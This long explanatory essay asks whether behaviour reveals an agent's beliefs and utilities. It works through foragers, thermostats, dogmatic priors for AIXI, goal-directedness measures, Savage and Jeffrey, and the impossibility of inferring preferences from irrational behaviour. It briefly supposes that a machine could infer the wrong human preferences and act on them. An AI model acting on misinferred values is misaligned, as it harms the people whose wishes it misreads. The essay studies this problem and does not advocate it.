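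Even an agent that moves in circles can satisfy the axioms. A commenter on *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin*, an essay about when a purpose describes an agent better than a procedure does, imagined an agent that goes from state A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. If each move shows that the agent ranks the new state above the old one, then it ranks B above A, C above B and A above C, and no assignment of utilities to the three states can match that ranking. The essay's author replied that a utility function can depend on the whole history. Such a function can assign higher utility to histories in which B follows A, C follows B and A follows C, and the circling agent maximises it.

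The disagreement comes from using different kinds of utility function. A utility function that depends only on states rules out some behaviour. If utility can depend on the agent's whole history, any behaviour maximises some utility function, because the agent never returns to an earlier history. Defining utility over histories also defeats the argument that a trader can exploit an agent with circular preferences, since an agent that likes histories full of circular trades loses nothing it cares about by making them.

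### The Roomba and the thermostat

Tyler welcomed this generality. In another online discussion he applied the framework to a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. He wrote that it behaves as though it values clean rooms, and that its beliefs are about such things as whether it has just bumped into a wall. A commenter who owned a Roomba disagreed. Theirs could detect an unusually dirty patch and cleaned it until the dirt was gone, but it couldn't tell whether the room was clean, and it kept going until its battery ran out or someone switched it off. The commenter concluded that the Roomba aimed to remove heavy dirt, and that the clean room was its owner's aim.

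The commenter wanted Tyler to state the Roomba's utility function and show how the machine's workings make it choose the acts that maximise that function. Tyler thought this was like having to exhibit a suspension bridge to prove that people can build them. When the commenter asked about a thermostat instead, Tyler described a function that takes the system's state and sensory inputs, scores its possible outputs and picks the highest-scoring one. He said the function is simple for a thermostat with a bimetallic strip, which bends in proportion to the temperature. The commenter asked what exactly the function was, and could find only the trivial one.

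Tyler answered that the Pythagorean theorem is also a tautology and is still useful. He argued that dividing an agent into a utility function and beliefs separates what stays fixed from what the environment changes, and shows where the agent wants to steer the future. Another commenter replied that knowing what people want helps us predict them because it rules out most of the many things they could do. A thermostat, the commenter said, can do so little that a utility function adds nothing once we know what it does. Tyler left the discussion without writing down a utility function.

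If the thermostat is set to 19 degrees and T is the temperature of the room, Tyler could reasonably have used −|T − 19| as its utility function. This function separates a lasting aim from a changing reading, as he wanted, and it also implies behaviour that the thermostat isn't wired for. For example, something that really maximised it would close an open window if it knew how. The function Tyler described has no such implications, because it already includes every response the thermostat makes.

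### Beliefs can fit any behaviour too

Even if we ban trivial utility functions and keep the forager's original utilities, we can still explain almost anything it does by choosing its beliefs. If it eats gravel, we can say it believes gravel is nourishing. If it stands on one leg all day, we can say it believes something terrible will happen when it lowers the other foot. Experience will not correct this last belief, because the forager never lowers that foot.

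*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved a general result of this kind about AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent, which no computer can run exactly. AIXI repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It starts with a universal prior, which gives a positive initial probability to every environment in a broad class that includes all the computable ones. It updates these probabilities by Bayes's rule and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. A common prior favours environments with short programs, but a program's length depends on the programming language, and the theory does not specify one.

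Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy π, any universal prior ξ and any ε above 0, there is another universal prior, ξ′, which they call a dogmatic prior. Under ξ′, π's next action is the only optimal one, provided that the agent has followed π so far and that the average discounted reward ξ predicts for continuing with π is above ε. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that there are finitely many actions and observations, and that the discount weights have a finite sum.

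The proof adds an environment that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π. Once the agent departs from π, this environment gives a reward of 0 for ever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. The dogmatic prior mixes this environment with ξ in the ratio 1 to ε. If ε is 0.1, the added environment has a weight of 10/11 and ξ has a weight of 1/11.

1. While the agent follows π, both parts of the mixture predict the same observations, so no evidence can shift weight from one to the other.
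2. If the agent continues with π, both parts predict the same reward, which is above 0.1 by assumption.
3. If the agent departs from π, hell gives it 0 and ξ gives it at most 1, so it expects at most 1/11, or about 0.09.
4. The agent therefore continues with π.

For other values of ε, departing is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. The agent departs from π only when it expects very little value from following it.

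Such an agent can perform very badly. If it gets a reward of 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly, a dogmatic prior can make it follow a policy that gets only one digit in three right, which is worse than guessing. If the agent cares only about a fixed, finite number of steps, π doesn't have to be computable, and there is also an indifference prior, under which all policies are equally good. This prior amounts to believing that something scrambles the agent's actions at random before they take effect. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a third bad prior, which stops a computable variant of AIXI from acting at all.

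A dogmatic agent learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, and its errors concern actions it never tries. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), good exploration can reduce the problem. One method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probabilities, and acts for a while as if it were true. Such an agent would sometimes test whether hell exists. But Leike and Hutter describe an exploring agent that must take actions it knows are probably very harmful or dangerous.

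The result has exceptions. For example, Bayesian agents eventually do well if they look further and further ahead and consider only environments where they can always get from one state to another, so that no bad state is permanent. But if any prior is allowed, nearly any fixed rule can be explained as the choice of a maximiser with poor beliefs, even if its preferences stay the same.

### Keeping the utility function fixed

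We can give the claim some content by choosing the utility function before the agent enters the new environment. If we infer the forager's utilities at home and keep them fixed in the valley, we can predict that it will still choose the safe nuts over the berries. If we can revise the utilities whenever it surprises us, we can't use them to predict anything, because when it takes the berries we can say that it no longer likes nuts.

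The commenter who described the circling agent made a similar point about lists of observed acts. Someone who has watched the agent go from A to B to C and back to A can fit a utility function to that history. But many functions fit it, and they lead to different predictions about whether the agent will go to B next or stay at A.

Requiring the utility function to stay the same in every environment does not exclude every trivial one. For example, the function could always assign 1 to eating anything red and 0 to anything else. This correctly predicts the behaviour of a creature that eats anything red, but the rule "eat anything red" makes the same predictions without a utility function. We also have to restrict the agent's beliefs. Requiring them to change only with the evidence isn't enough, because even a dogmatic agent updates correctly throughout.

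### Simpler than a list of the behaviour

Another restriction is that the utility function must be simpler than a description of what the agent does. *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* defines an agent's telos as

telos = behaviour complexity + C − utility complexity.

Behaviour complexity is roughly the length, in bits, of the shortest program that maps the agent's history to its next act. Utility complexity is based on the shortest program for a utility function that those acts maximise. The constant C is the number of extra bits needed to convert a description of the behaviour into the trivial utility function. That function contains the whole description, so an agent has a telos of about zero if no simpler utility function fits its behaviour.

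The essay's example of high telos is an imagined AI that makes as many paperclips as possible. A list of its responses to every obstacle would be enormous, but its utility function only has to recognise paperclips. A pocket calculator has low telos, because its goal of answering each sum correctly is as complex as the procedure for doing so. The author suspects that humans fall in between, which would explain why people call us adaptation-executers, but offers no measurement.

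A function that gives 0 to everything is even simpler than one that counts paperclips, and every behaviour maximises it. The essay therefore takes the complexity of the utility function and adds the number of bits needed to pick out the agent's behaviour from all those that maximise the function. If 1,024 equally probable behaviours maximise it, this takes 10 bits. If the function is always 0, it takes nearly as many bits as describing the behaviour from scratch.

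The complexity of beliefs must also count, or one could move the list of behaviour into them. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior does this, since the procedure for building it includes a description of π. The telos essay prevents this by giving every agent the same prior, based on program length. The shared prior works if the forager learned the figure of 0.9 from berries at home. But if the forager was born with that estimate, the definition would have to treat the mistake as part of its preferences.

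### Agents and devices

No algorithm can find the shortest program in general, so telos is impossible to calculate exactly. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, proposed a comparison that one can calculate in small cases. A device, in their terms, is a system described by a mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent is one described by a goal that it pursues. They give each description a prior probability of one half and ask how well it predicts the system's acts. By Bayes's rule,

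P(agent | acts) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device),

where each M is the probability that the description gave to those acts, averaged over all the goals or all the mappings it allows.

The test used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device description, a fixed rule chooses each move based on the triangle's last move and what is in front of it (a wall, an empty cell or one of the four balloons). There are 24 such combinations and four possible moves, which gives 4^24 possible rules, or about 280 trillion. The agent description has only four possible goals, one for each balloon. In this description, the triangle knows the map and usually takes a best move towards its goal, with some rate of error.

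The scores below are negative natural logarithms of the probabilities, so lower is better. A difference of 7 corresponds to odds of about 1,100 to 1.

| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 0.00 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 1.00 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough | 83.53 | 72.04 | 1.00 |
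| Turned when it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | 0.00 |
| Headed for one balloon, then went to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | 1.00 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

The triangle that took 66 steps performed poorly but still counted as an agent, because few fixed rules would have led it to the blue balloon. A short rule about turning predicts the path of the wall-following triangle better than any of the four goals does, even though that triangle might seem to want to avoid walls.

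The triangle that changed course counts as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues allowed for changes of goal. Without this, the agent description scored 92.14, much worse than the device description. False beliefs would probably have a similar effect. If someone moved a balloon and the triangle went to the balloon's old position, the triangle would look like a poor agent unless the comparison included agents with outdated beliefs about where the balloon was. The general theory allows for imperfect models of the environment, but the experiments do not use them.

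The comparison is useful here because allowing for false beliefs can worsen the agent score. Suppose each goal could come with any of a thousand maps, all equally probable. Each pair of goal and map would start with a thousandth of the goal's original weight, which could add as much as ln 1000, or 6.9, to the agent score. The triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon led by only 6.85, so the change could cancel its lead. Poor beliefs are therefore a better explanation when there are few possible mistakes, or when one mistake accounts for many acts.

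The thermostat, which Dennett called the simplest artefact that we can treat as having beliefs and desires, is a borderline case under this comparison. Orseau and colleagues explain that its mechanical description, "start heating if the temperature is too low", is about as simple as its goal description, "keep the temperature near the setting". AlphaGo's policy network, which can play Go well without searching ahead, is a clearer case of an agent. A mechanical description of it is mostly a huge list of numbers, but the goal description, "it wants to win at Go", is short. A system can therefore count as an agent under this definition even if it never compares the consequences of its moves.

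*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) also uses a ratio of probabilities, but both of the descriptions it compares involve utility functions. One method draws a reward function at random from all possible reward functions and picks a near-optimal policy for it. The other, more goal-directed method puts rewards on only a few states or transitions. A policy counts as goal-directed if it is more likely under the second method than under the first, so having some utility function is not enough.

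### Changing the means

A system that pursues a goal should change what it does when the goal requires it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, illustrate this with a mouse and a piece of cheese that is equally likely to be on its left or its right. They score the mouse by how much better we can predict its moves if we assume that it pursues the cheese, with whatever level of competence fits best, than if we give left and right equal odds. Equal odds give each move a log probability of −0.69. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the assumption raises the average to −0.50, so the mouse scores 0.19. If it always goes to the cheese, it scores 0.69, the maximum.

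By the same formula, a mouse that always goes left scores 0, although it gets the cheese half the time. It would score 0.69 if we let its utility depend on its own moves, since we could say that it wants to go left. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals over things other than the system's acts, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. (A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure treats avoiding an outcome as being just as goal-directed as seeking it.)

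The score applies to the environment where it is measured. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a goal may predict behaviour well in one environment only because it correlates with the system's true goal there. They suggest that intervening on the system might distinguish the two goals, but leave this for later work.

The commenter who argued with Tyler about the Roomba recommended an intervention of this kind, the test for the controlled variable. We disturb a quantity that a system might be keeping steady and see whether the system counteracts the disturbance. A thermostat passes if we open a window, because it turns on the heating when the room cools. But if we replace the heater with a cooler, the thermostat switches on the cooler whenever the room is too cold, and makes it colder still. Something that wanted the room at 19 degrees, and had learned what its switch now did, would stop turning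 the cooler on when the room was too cold.

### Berries behind a hedge

The same test can distinguish the original forager from a rule-follower that eats anything red within reach and otherwise keeps walking, even though the two behave alike at home.

If the berries are now behind a thorn hedge with a gap some distance away, and both creatures can see the gap, the rule-follower has nothing red within reach, so it walks on. The original forager still expects 7 from eating the berries. If the effort of walking to the gap has a utility of −2, it expects 7 − 2 = 5 and goes round. If the effort has a utility of −8, it expects −1 and doesn't go. We can therefore predict that it will make a detour, and how long a detour it will accept, from the utilities and beliefs we attributed to it at home.

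| Situation at home | Original forager | Rule-follower |
|---|---|---|
| Red berries within reach | Eats them | Eats them |
| Berries behind the hedge, detour costs 2 | Goes round and eats them | Walks on |
| Berries behind the hedge, detour costs 8 | Leaves them | Walks on |
| Red pebbles that it can see are stones | Leaves them | Eats them |
| Red berries that someone dyes blue while it watches | Eats them | Walks on |

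In the valley, the original forager keeps its mistaken estimate, so it goes round the hedge to eat the berries and averages −11 − 2 = −13. The rule-follower walks on and gets 0. The maximiser does worse because it is better at reaching the berries, which it mistakenly expects to be a meal. An observer who judged the two by their results would mistake the rule-follower for the maximiser.

To fit the behaviour, the rule-follower description would need one clause for walking round hedges, another for berries across a stream, another for berries under a stone, and more to say when the effort is too great. With enough obstacles, it would become the long list of behaviour that the utility function was supposed to replace. The description of the original forager needs only its utilities, its estimate of 0.9 and some knowledge of how to get about.

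A creature that doesn't get past the hedge to the berries may still be maximising expected utility, since it may not have noticed the gap or may think the hedge has no end. The test works best with obstacles that the creature has already shown it understands. A detour shows that the creature wants the berries, but not whether it thinks they are safe or doesn't mind being sick.

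## Can behaviour show whether beliefs or preferences are at fault?

It is hard to tell a forager that trusts the berries too much from one that hardly minds being sick. We can compare the original forager with a "hardy forager" that knows the true probability in the valley, 0.3, but values a meal at 30 and sickness at only about −2.86.

| | Original forager | Hardy forager |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that berries are safe | 0.9 | 0.3 |
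| Utility of a meal | 10 | 30 |
| Utility of sickness | −20 | −2.86 |
| Safe berries contribute | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.3 × 30 = 9 |
| Poisonous berries contribute | 0.1 × (−20) = −2 | 0.7 × (−2.86) = −2 |
| Expected utility of eating | 7 | 7 |

Expected utility depends only on the products of probabilities and utilities, and here the products match. Both foragers expect 7 from eating, so both eat. But only the original forager has made a mistake. In the valley it averages −11 by its own utilities, while the hardy forager averages 7, as it expected.

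We can do the same for any agent. Take its probabilities P and utilities U, and choose any other probabilities Q that are positive for the same states. Then define new utilities:

V(a, s) = U(a, s) × P(s) / Q(s).

Therefore Q(s)V(a, s) = P(s)U(a, s) for every act and state, so each act has the same expected utility as before and the ranking of acts stays the same. For the hardy forager, the factor P(s)/Q(s) is 0.9/0.3 = 3 if the berries are safe and 0.1/0.7 = 1/7 if they are poisonous. We could also have given the forager a probability of 0.5 or 0.01 that the berries are safe and adjusted its utilities to fit.

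### Prizes that keep their value

The factor applies to every outcome in a state, which gives the hardy forager some odd tastes. The original forager values nuts at 8. To agree with the original forager about nuts as well as berries, the hardy forager must value nuts at 24 when the red berries are safe and at 8/7, or about 1.14, when they are poisonous. Economists call this state-dependent utility.

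If an outcome is worth the same in every state, as Savage assumed, an agent's bets reveal its beliefs. Suppose a forager can choose between winning nuts if a bush is safe and winning nuts if it is poisonous. The original forager expects 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 from betting on safe and 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 from betting on poisonous. A forager that gives safe a probability of 0.3 and always values nuts at 8 expects 2.4 and 5.6, so it bets the other way. But if the hardy forager, which also gives safe a probability of 0.3, values nuts at 24 when the bush is safe and 1.14 when it is poisonous, it expects 7.2 and 0.8 and makes the same bet as the original forager.

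Savage's axioms cannot rule this out. His third postulate requires outcomes to be ranked the same way in every state, and the hardy forager always ranks a meal above nuts, nuts above nothing and nothing above sickness. It also satisfies the other axioms, because they concern only the ranking of acts, and it ranks acts exactly as the original forager does. The axioms yield a unique probability function only because Savage's theory assumes that an act with the same outcome in every state has the same utility in every state. No choice could refute that assumption, so *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* describes it as a convention.

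The same bets can fit more than one combination of beliefs and preferences. Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind raised this problem in the 1980s, as did Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane in 1990, with an example about currencies. In a simplified version, a dollar will buy either 100 or 150 yen tomorrow, and a bettor is indifferent between winning a dollar if the rate is 100 and winning a dollar if it is 150. If a dollar is worth the same to the bettor at both rates, the bettor thinks the two rates equally probable. But these prizes are also worth 100 yen and 150 yen. If instead a yen is worth the same at both rates, and utility is proportional to the number of yen, the bettor gives the rate of 100 a probability of 0.6, because 0.6 × 100 = 0.4 × 150.

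Choices can reveal some kinds of state-dependence. Someone who prefers to win an umbrella if it rains but an ice cream if it is sunny breaks Savage's rule that the prize must not affect which event one bets on. Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, show that dropping this rule from Savage's axioms gives the version of the theory in which utility depends on the state. The hardy forager, however, obeys the rule because all its utilities change by the same factor.

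Theorists often handle the umbrella example by describing outcomes in more detail. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Decision Theory*, the example is lemonade, which is better on hot days, so the outcome should be "I drink lemonade this weekend in hot weather". But Savage's theorem requires the agent to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including an act that results in lemonade in hot weather when the weather is cold. The forager would similarly have to rank an act in which safe berries poison it.

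In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler start from a ranking of acts that fits many probability functions and give economic reasons for selecting one. With Vind, they had also proposed asking how the agent would rank acts if the states had stipulated probabilities. This requires information beyond the agent's actual choices, but it could distinguish the two foragers.

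If probabilities merely summarise choices, as the behavioural reading holds, then without Savage's convention there may be nothing more to discover about the foragers. *Realism and representations in decision theory* argues instead that descriptions can imply the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. This seems right for the foragers, because one learned that berries are usually safe and the other that they usually aren't, even if no choice between berries and nuts shows it.

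### Jeffrey's alternative

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided the problem of giving an outcome the same value in every state. In his theory, acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, and the agent ranks propositions by how much it would like them to be true. "I eat and the berries are safe" is one such proposition. The desirability of a proposition A is the average desirability of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by their probabilities given A:

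Des(A) = Σ Des(Aᵢ) P(Aᵢ | A).

The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied axioms for this theory. One of them, averaging, requires "A or B" to rank between A and B when A and B cannot both be true. Another, impartiality, takes the place of Savage's rule about prizes. Suppose A and B are equally good, and "A or C" is as good as "B or C" for some third, better proposition C. Then A and B must be equally probable, so replacing C with any other such proposition must also give two equally good results. Jeffrey admitted that this axiom has little appeal of its own: "The axiom is there because we need it".

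Bolker's axioms do not fix the probabilities completely. We can replace P and Des with

P′(A) = P(A) × [d + c Des(A)] and Des′(A) = a Des(A) / [d + c Des(A)].

The ranking stays the same if a and d are positive, the brackets are positive for every proposition and the new probabilities add up to 1. (We could also shift the zero point of desirability.)

In Jeffrey's theory, an agent assigns probabilities to its own acts, so suppose the original forager thinks it is equally likely to eat the berries or leave them, whether or not they are safe. Setting a = 0.5625, c = −0.125 and d = 1.4375 gives the following.

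| Proposition | Old probability | Old desirability | New probability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eats, berries safe | 0.45 | 10 | 0.084 | 30 |
| Eats, berries poisonous | 0.05 | −20 | 0.197 | −2.86 |
| Leaves, berries safe | 0.45 | 0 | 0.647 | 0 |
| Leaves, berries poisonous | 0.05 | 0 | 0.072 | 0 |

The new forager has the same utilities as the hardy forager. Given that it eats the berries, the probability that they are safe is 0.084/(0.084 + 0.197) = 0.3, but given that it leaves them, the probability is still 0.9, so it treats its own eating as a sign of poison. The probability stays at 0.9 because the change cannot alter the odds between two equally desirable propositions, and leaving the berries is worth 0 whether or not they are safe. Jeffrey's theory therefore excludes the simple hardy forager, which gives the berries a 0.3 probability of being safe whatever it does.

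It does so using rankings that we may be unable to observe. The original forager would rather learn that it either eats safe berries or leaves poisonous ones, which has a desirability of 9, than learn that the berries are safe, which has a desirability of 5. The simple hardy forager has the reverse ranking, with desirabilities of 9 and 15. But a forager cannot choose to make berries safe, so we might have to ask it how welcome the news would be.

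The remaining freedom disappears if desirability has no upper or lower limit. Any c other than 0 would then make the brackets negative for some very good or very bad proposition, so c must be 0 and the probabilities stay the same. *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* gives this as one way to make the probabilities unique. Another is to start from both the agent's preferences and its judgements about which propositions are more probable.

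When several probability functions fit the same preference ranking, they must disagree about which of some propositions is more probable, not only about exact numbers. Steele and Stefánsson (2020), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, cite a theorem that two probability functions on an infinite domain are identical if they put all propositions in the same order. In the table, "eats, berries safe" starts out more probable than "eats, berries poisonous" and ends up less probable.

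### Why have beliefs and values at all?

If the same preferences fit different combinations of beliefs and values, why separate the two at all? The computer engineer Wei Dai asked this on the forum LessWrong in *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* (2009), concerned that we treat beliefs as more objective than values. For example, Yudkowsky had proposed an AI that would work out what an ideal humanity would want. It would correct people's mistaken beliefs but treat their values with much more respect. If the line between beliefs and values is arbitrary, so is the decision about what to correct.

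Part of the question is why human preferences have the structure of expected utility. Wei Dai gives an example with three boxes. One visibly holds an apple, another an orange, and the third, which costs a penny, holds whichever fruit a coin toss selected. An expected-utility maximiser has no reason to buy the third box, because an even chance of an apple or an orange cannot be worth more than the better of the two. This follows from the independence axiom, which human preferences seem roughly to satisfy, though Wei Dai did not know why.

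The other part is why we represent that structure with one probability function and one utility function. Vladimir Nesov had shown in *Bayesian utility* (2009) that two probability functions would do. Shift the utilities so that they are all positive, then scale them so that the products of probability and utility add up to 1. These products form a second probability function, Q, which Nesov calls "shouldness". For any event A,

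EU(A) = Q(A) / P(A).

Bayes's rule updates probability (P) and shouldness (Q) in the same way, and we can also mix the two without changing how outcomes are ranked. Suppose two outcomes each have a probability of 0.5, and their shouldness is 0.8 and 0.2. Their expected utilities, Q/P, are 1.6 and 0.4. If we replace each function with three quarters of itself plus one quarter of the other, the expected utilities become 0.725/0.575, or about 1.26, and 0.275/0.425, or about 0.65. The order is the same, but each function now contains some of what we had called belief and some of what we had called value.

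Nesov also shows that an agent's ranking of events can provide evidence about its beliefs. Suppose an agent ranks a above b and b above c. If it considers all three equally probable, it must rank "a or c" above "b or c". For example, if their utilities are 10, 6 and 0, the pairs have expected utilities of 5 and 3. But if the agent assigns a, b and c probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, the expected utilities are 2 and about 3.3, so the order reverses. An agent with the reversed ranking cannot consider the three outcomes equally probable. One commenter objected that many such events are not available actions, so this evidence may never appear in the agent's choices.

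Commenters gave several answers to Wei Dai's question. One is that separating beliefs from values saves work, because new evidence changes the probabilities but not the utilities. An agent with two probability functions would have to update both. Another is that people can share information more easily if they start with similar beliefs and differ mainly in their values. Someone who trusts an expert can then adopt the expert's conclusion without going through all the evidence. A third is that an agent can reuse a belief free of values for different purposes. If the forager knows where the berries grow, it can use this to find food, avoid poison or set a trap for a bird. The commenter who gave this answer thought that sea slugs and Roombas lack the separation because it would not be worth the extra complexity.

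These are reasons for building an agent with separate beliefs and values, but they don't show that a given animal has them. Another commenter argued that evolution keeps values fixed and lets beliefs change, because an animal that revised its basic goals would leave fewer descendants. Someone replied with the example of a dog that stops barking after being poked with a hot poker. The dog may have learned that barking leads to pain, which it always disliked. Or the experience may have weakened the connections that make it bark. We could then describe the change equally well as a new belief or a lower value for barking. We could try to find out which happened by giving the dog a reason to bark that outweighs the pain, or by letting it see someone take the poker away. A dog with a belief about the poker should start barking again sooner than one that has lost the habit.

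Some commenters denied that people separate beliefs from values as neatly as the theory does. People often reject an unwelcome fact about something they like, and one commenter reported sometimes adopting beliefs to make friends. Nesov suggested that the division reflects what we know how to formalise. We can write down probabilities for a narrow problem, hand them to a machine and use our own judgement for the rest, which we call values. On this view, the boundary depends on our tools as well as on the mind we are describing.

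### Agents that may reason badly

Both foragers reason correctly from their beliefs. If an agent may also reason badly, many more descriptions fit its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) study this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They focus on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program tries to infer what someone wants from what they do. They divide an agent into a reward function, R, which records what it wants, and a planner, p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's biases and limitations, including false beliefs. A planner and reward function together fit the agent's behaviour if p(R) is its actual policy.

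Any reward function fits any policy, given the right planner. These pairs all fit the original forager:

| What it wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Meals without sickness | Picks the best act, but overestimates how many berries are safe |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed routine, whatever it wants |
| To do whatever it in fact does | Picks the best act |
| Sickness without meals | Picks the worst act, and overestimates how many berries are safe |

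If we reverse the forager's utilities, eating has an expected utility of −7 and leaving has 0. A planner that always picks the option with the lowest expected utility therefore eats. The forager that wants to do whatever it does has the trivial utility function again.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest pair that fits does not solve the problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair. Applying the planner to the reward function in any pair that fits generates the policy, so the policy is hardly more complex than the simplest such pair. But a pair whose reward function is zero everywhere needs only a copy of the policy and a short instruction to follow it, so it is also close to the simplest. The same holds for a pair whose reward function rewards whatever the policy does. Reversing both the planner and the reward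 function adds only two minus signs to the program, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any description people would find reasonable is more complex than these, because it would have to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as a bias also vary between cultures, between people and in the same person over time.

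In practice, a machine might learn the wrong preferences and act on them. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever such a machine does, there is a reward function that fits the person's behaviour and by which the machine's loss is at least half the loss from the worst possible mistake. They conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or how they are likely to reason, and that we cannot learn these assumptions from observation alone. For instance, we normally assume that someone who fails at an achievable task did not want to fail.

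One objection is that the reasonable description might be the simplest. If people's actions really do come from desires and imperfect reasoning, the shortest program for their behaviour may contain both, and descriptions that merely copy the behaviour would be slightly longer. Even if human biases are complicated, there may be no shorter way to generate the behaviour. A similar argument would count against physics, because we could replace the laws of nature with a complete list of events and a law that does nothing. This objection weakens the conjecture, but it does not solve the problem of the reversed pair. If the two minus signs take three extra bits, a rule that halves a description's weight for each bit favours the ordinary pair by only 8 to 1. More observations of behaviour cannot change these odds, because both pairs predict the same behaviour.

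Physics also differs in its purpose, which is mostly to predict. Even if we could predict everything a person does, we still wouldn't know which acts were mistakes. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, a follow-up to the paper, explains that we attribute preferences to people to find out what would satisfy them, rather than to predict them better. The simplest description for predicting people's acts may not be a good guide to what would satisfy them.

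Another objection is that people infer each other's preferences all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Using what people say about their preferences also requires an assumption, because speaking is itself behaviour. A routine with no preferences could produce the sentence "I wish I had exercised instead of watching television," so the sentence is evidence of a mistake only if we assume that people usually report their wishes truthfully.

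Armstrong and Mindermann reject the general solution of treating organisms' apparent mistakes as sensible choices for the environments in which their ancestors lived. They argue that this would be extremely difficult in practice and would require human goals to be roughly the same as evolution's. People's choice to have small families suggests that the two differ.

### Telling the foragers the truth

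We can try to distinguish the original forager from the hardy one by telling both that the valley's berries are unsafe, but the result depends on exactly what we tell them.

| What the foragers learn | Original forager | Hardy forager |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | Expects 7, eats | Expects 7, eats |
| All the berries are poisonous | Expects −20, leaves them | Expects −2.86, leaves them |
| There is a dead bird under the bush, which is ten times as likely if the berries are poisonous | Expects −5.79, leaves them | Expects −1.51, leaves them |
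| 30 per cent of the berries are safe | Expects −11, leaves them | Expects 7, eats |

Certainty that the berries are poisonous doesn't distinguish the foragers, because even the hardy one would rather go without than be sick. The dead bird doesn't distinguish them either, nor does any other sign of this sort, as long as they agree about how likely it is in each state. If a sign is k times as likely when the berries are poisonous as when they are safe, Bayes's rule makes eating worth 9 − 2k, divided by a positive number that differs between the foragers. Both therefore stop eating when k is above 4.5.

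Telling the two foragers the true share of safe berries does distinguish them, because it replaces their estimates instead of multiplying their odds by the same amount. Suppose both accept that the share is q. The original forager eats only if q is above two thirds. The hardy one eats when 30q − 2.86(1 − q) is positive, which requires q to be above about 0.087. They therefore act differently if the share is anywhere between 9 and 66 per cent. Karni, Schmeidler and Vind wanted to ask this kind of question, since it fixes the probabilities and lets only the utilities vary.

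The test assumes that the foragers understand the figure and believe it. Suppose a forager hears "30 per cent" and stops eating. It may be the original forager, which had overestimated the chance that the berries were safe. But it could also be a hardy forager that took the announcement as a warning, 21 times as likely if the berries are poisonous as if they are safe. Its estimate of the chance that they are safe would fall from 0.3 to 0.02, and it would stop too. We can rule this out only by assuming that a listener who trusts a figure adopts it. If the forager keeps eating, it may be hardy, or it may not believe us.

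An agent that behaves the same way after being given new information may have no relevant beliefs to correct. A Roomba held in the air, for example, keeps spinning its wheels whatever anyone tells it. A commenter in the discussion of Wei Dai's question imagined using a false name to hire someone to find errors in an encyclopaedia, when nobody reads the worker's emails and the promised pay will never come. If the worker learned this, they would check and then presumably stop, which would show that they had been working because of a false belief. A change in behaviour after new information is therefore better evidence about an agent's beliefs than no change. An agent that keeps eating red food after learning that it causes sickness could be indifferent to sickness, or could be following a rule of eating anything red.

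A simpler test is to ask the forager, if it can talk, what share of the berries it thinks are safe. An answer of 0.9 suggests that it is the original forager, and 0.3 suggests that it is the hardy one. We have to assume that the forager is sincere, knows its own expectations and uses numbers as we do. People often don't know why they choose as they do, but an estimate of the share of safe berries is easier to report than a motive.

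Using bets to tell the foragers apart requires a different assumption, that the prize is worth the same to a forager whether or not the berries are safe. This could easily be false for nuts, which may be worth less where the berries are safe because there is plenty to eat. A prize unrelated to food, such as a warm place to sleep, would be better. A warm bed might still be worth more to a sick forager, so we should also give the prize before the forager eats any berries. No prize is certain to keep its value, but if several unrelated prizes all lead to the same bets, it is less plausible that the value of every one has changed unnoticed.

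We can also watch the foragers in several valleys. If both can learn from the berries they eat, the original forager's estimate should fall towards 0.3 in the new valley, and it will stop eating once the estimate drops below two thirds. The hardy forager already has the right estimate and will keep eating. But behaviour would again fit both explanations if a meal could be worth more to the forager in valleys where most berries are safe. To rule this out, we must assume that it values a meal equally in every valley, which is Savage's convention again.

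According to Armstrong and Mindermann, if an agent always chooses optimally, watching it in enough environments can reveal what it wants, up to the choice of scale. Without that assumption, even a complete record of its choices in every environment cannot rule out the reversed pair, so statistical methods for inferring preferences have to assume something about how agents make mistakes. For the forager, a modest assumption is enough. If we grant that it prefers a meal to sickness and generally picks acts that it expects to turn out well, we can rule out the reversed pair and the routine that wants nothing. We can then tell from its response to an accurate figure for the valley's berries whether it had been mistaken about them.

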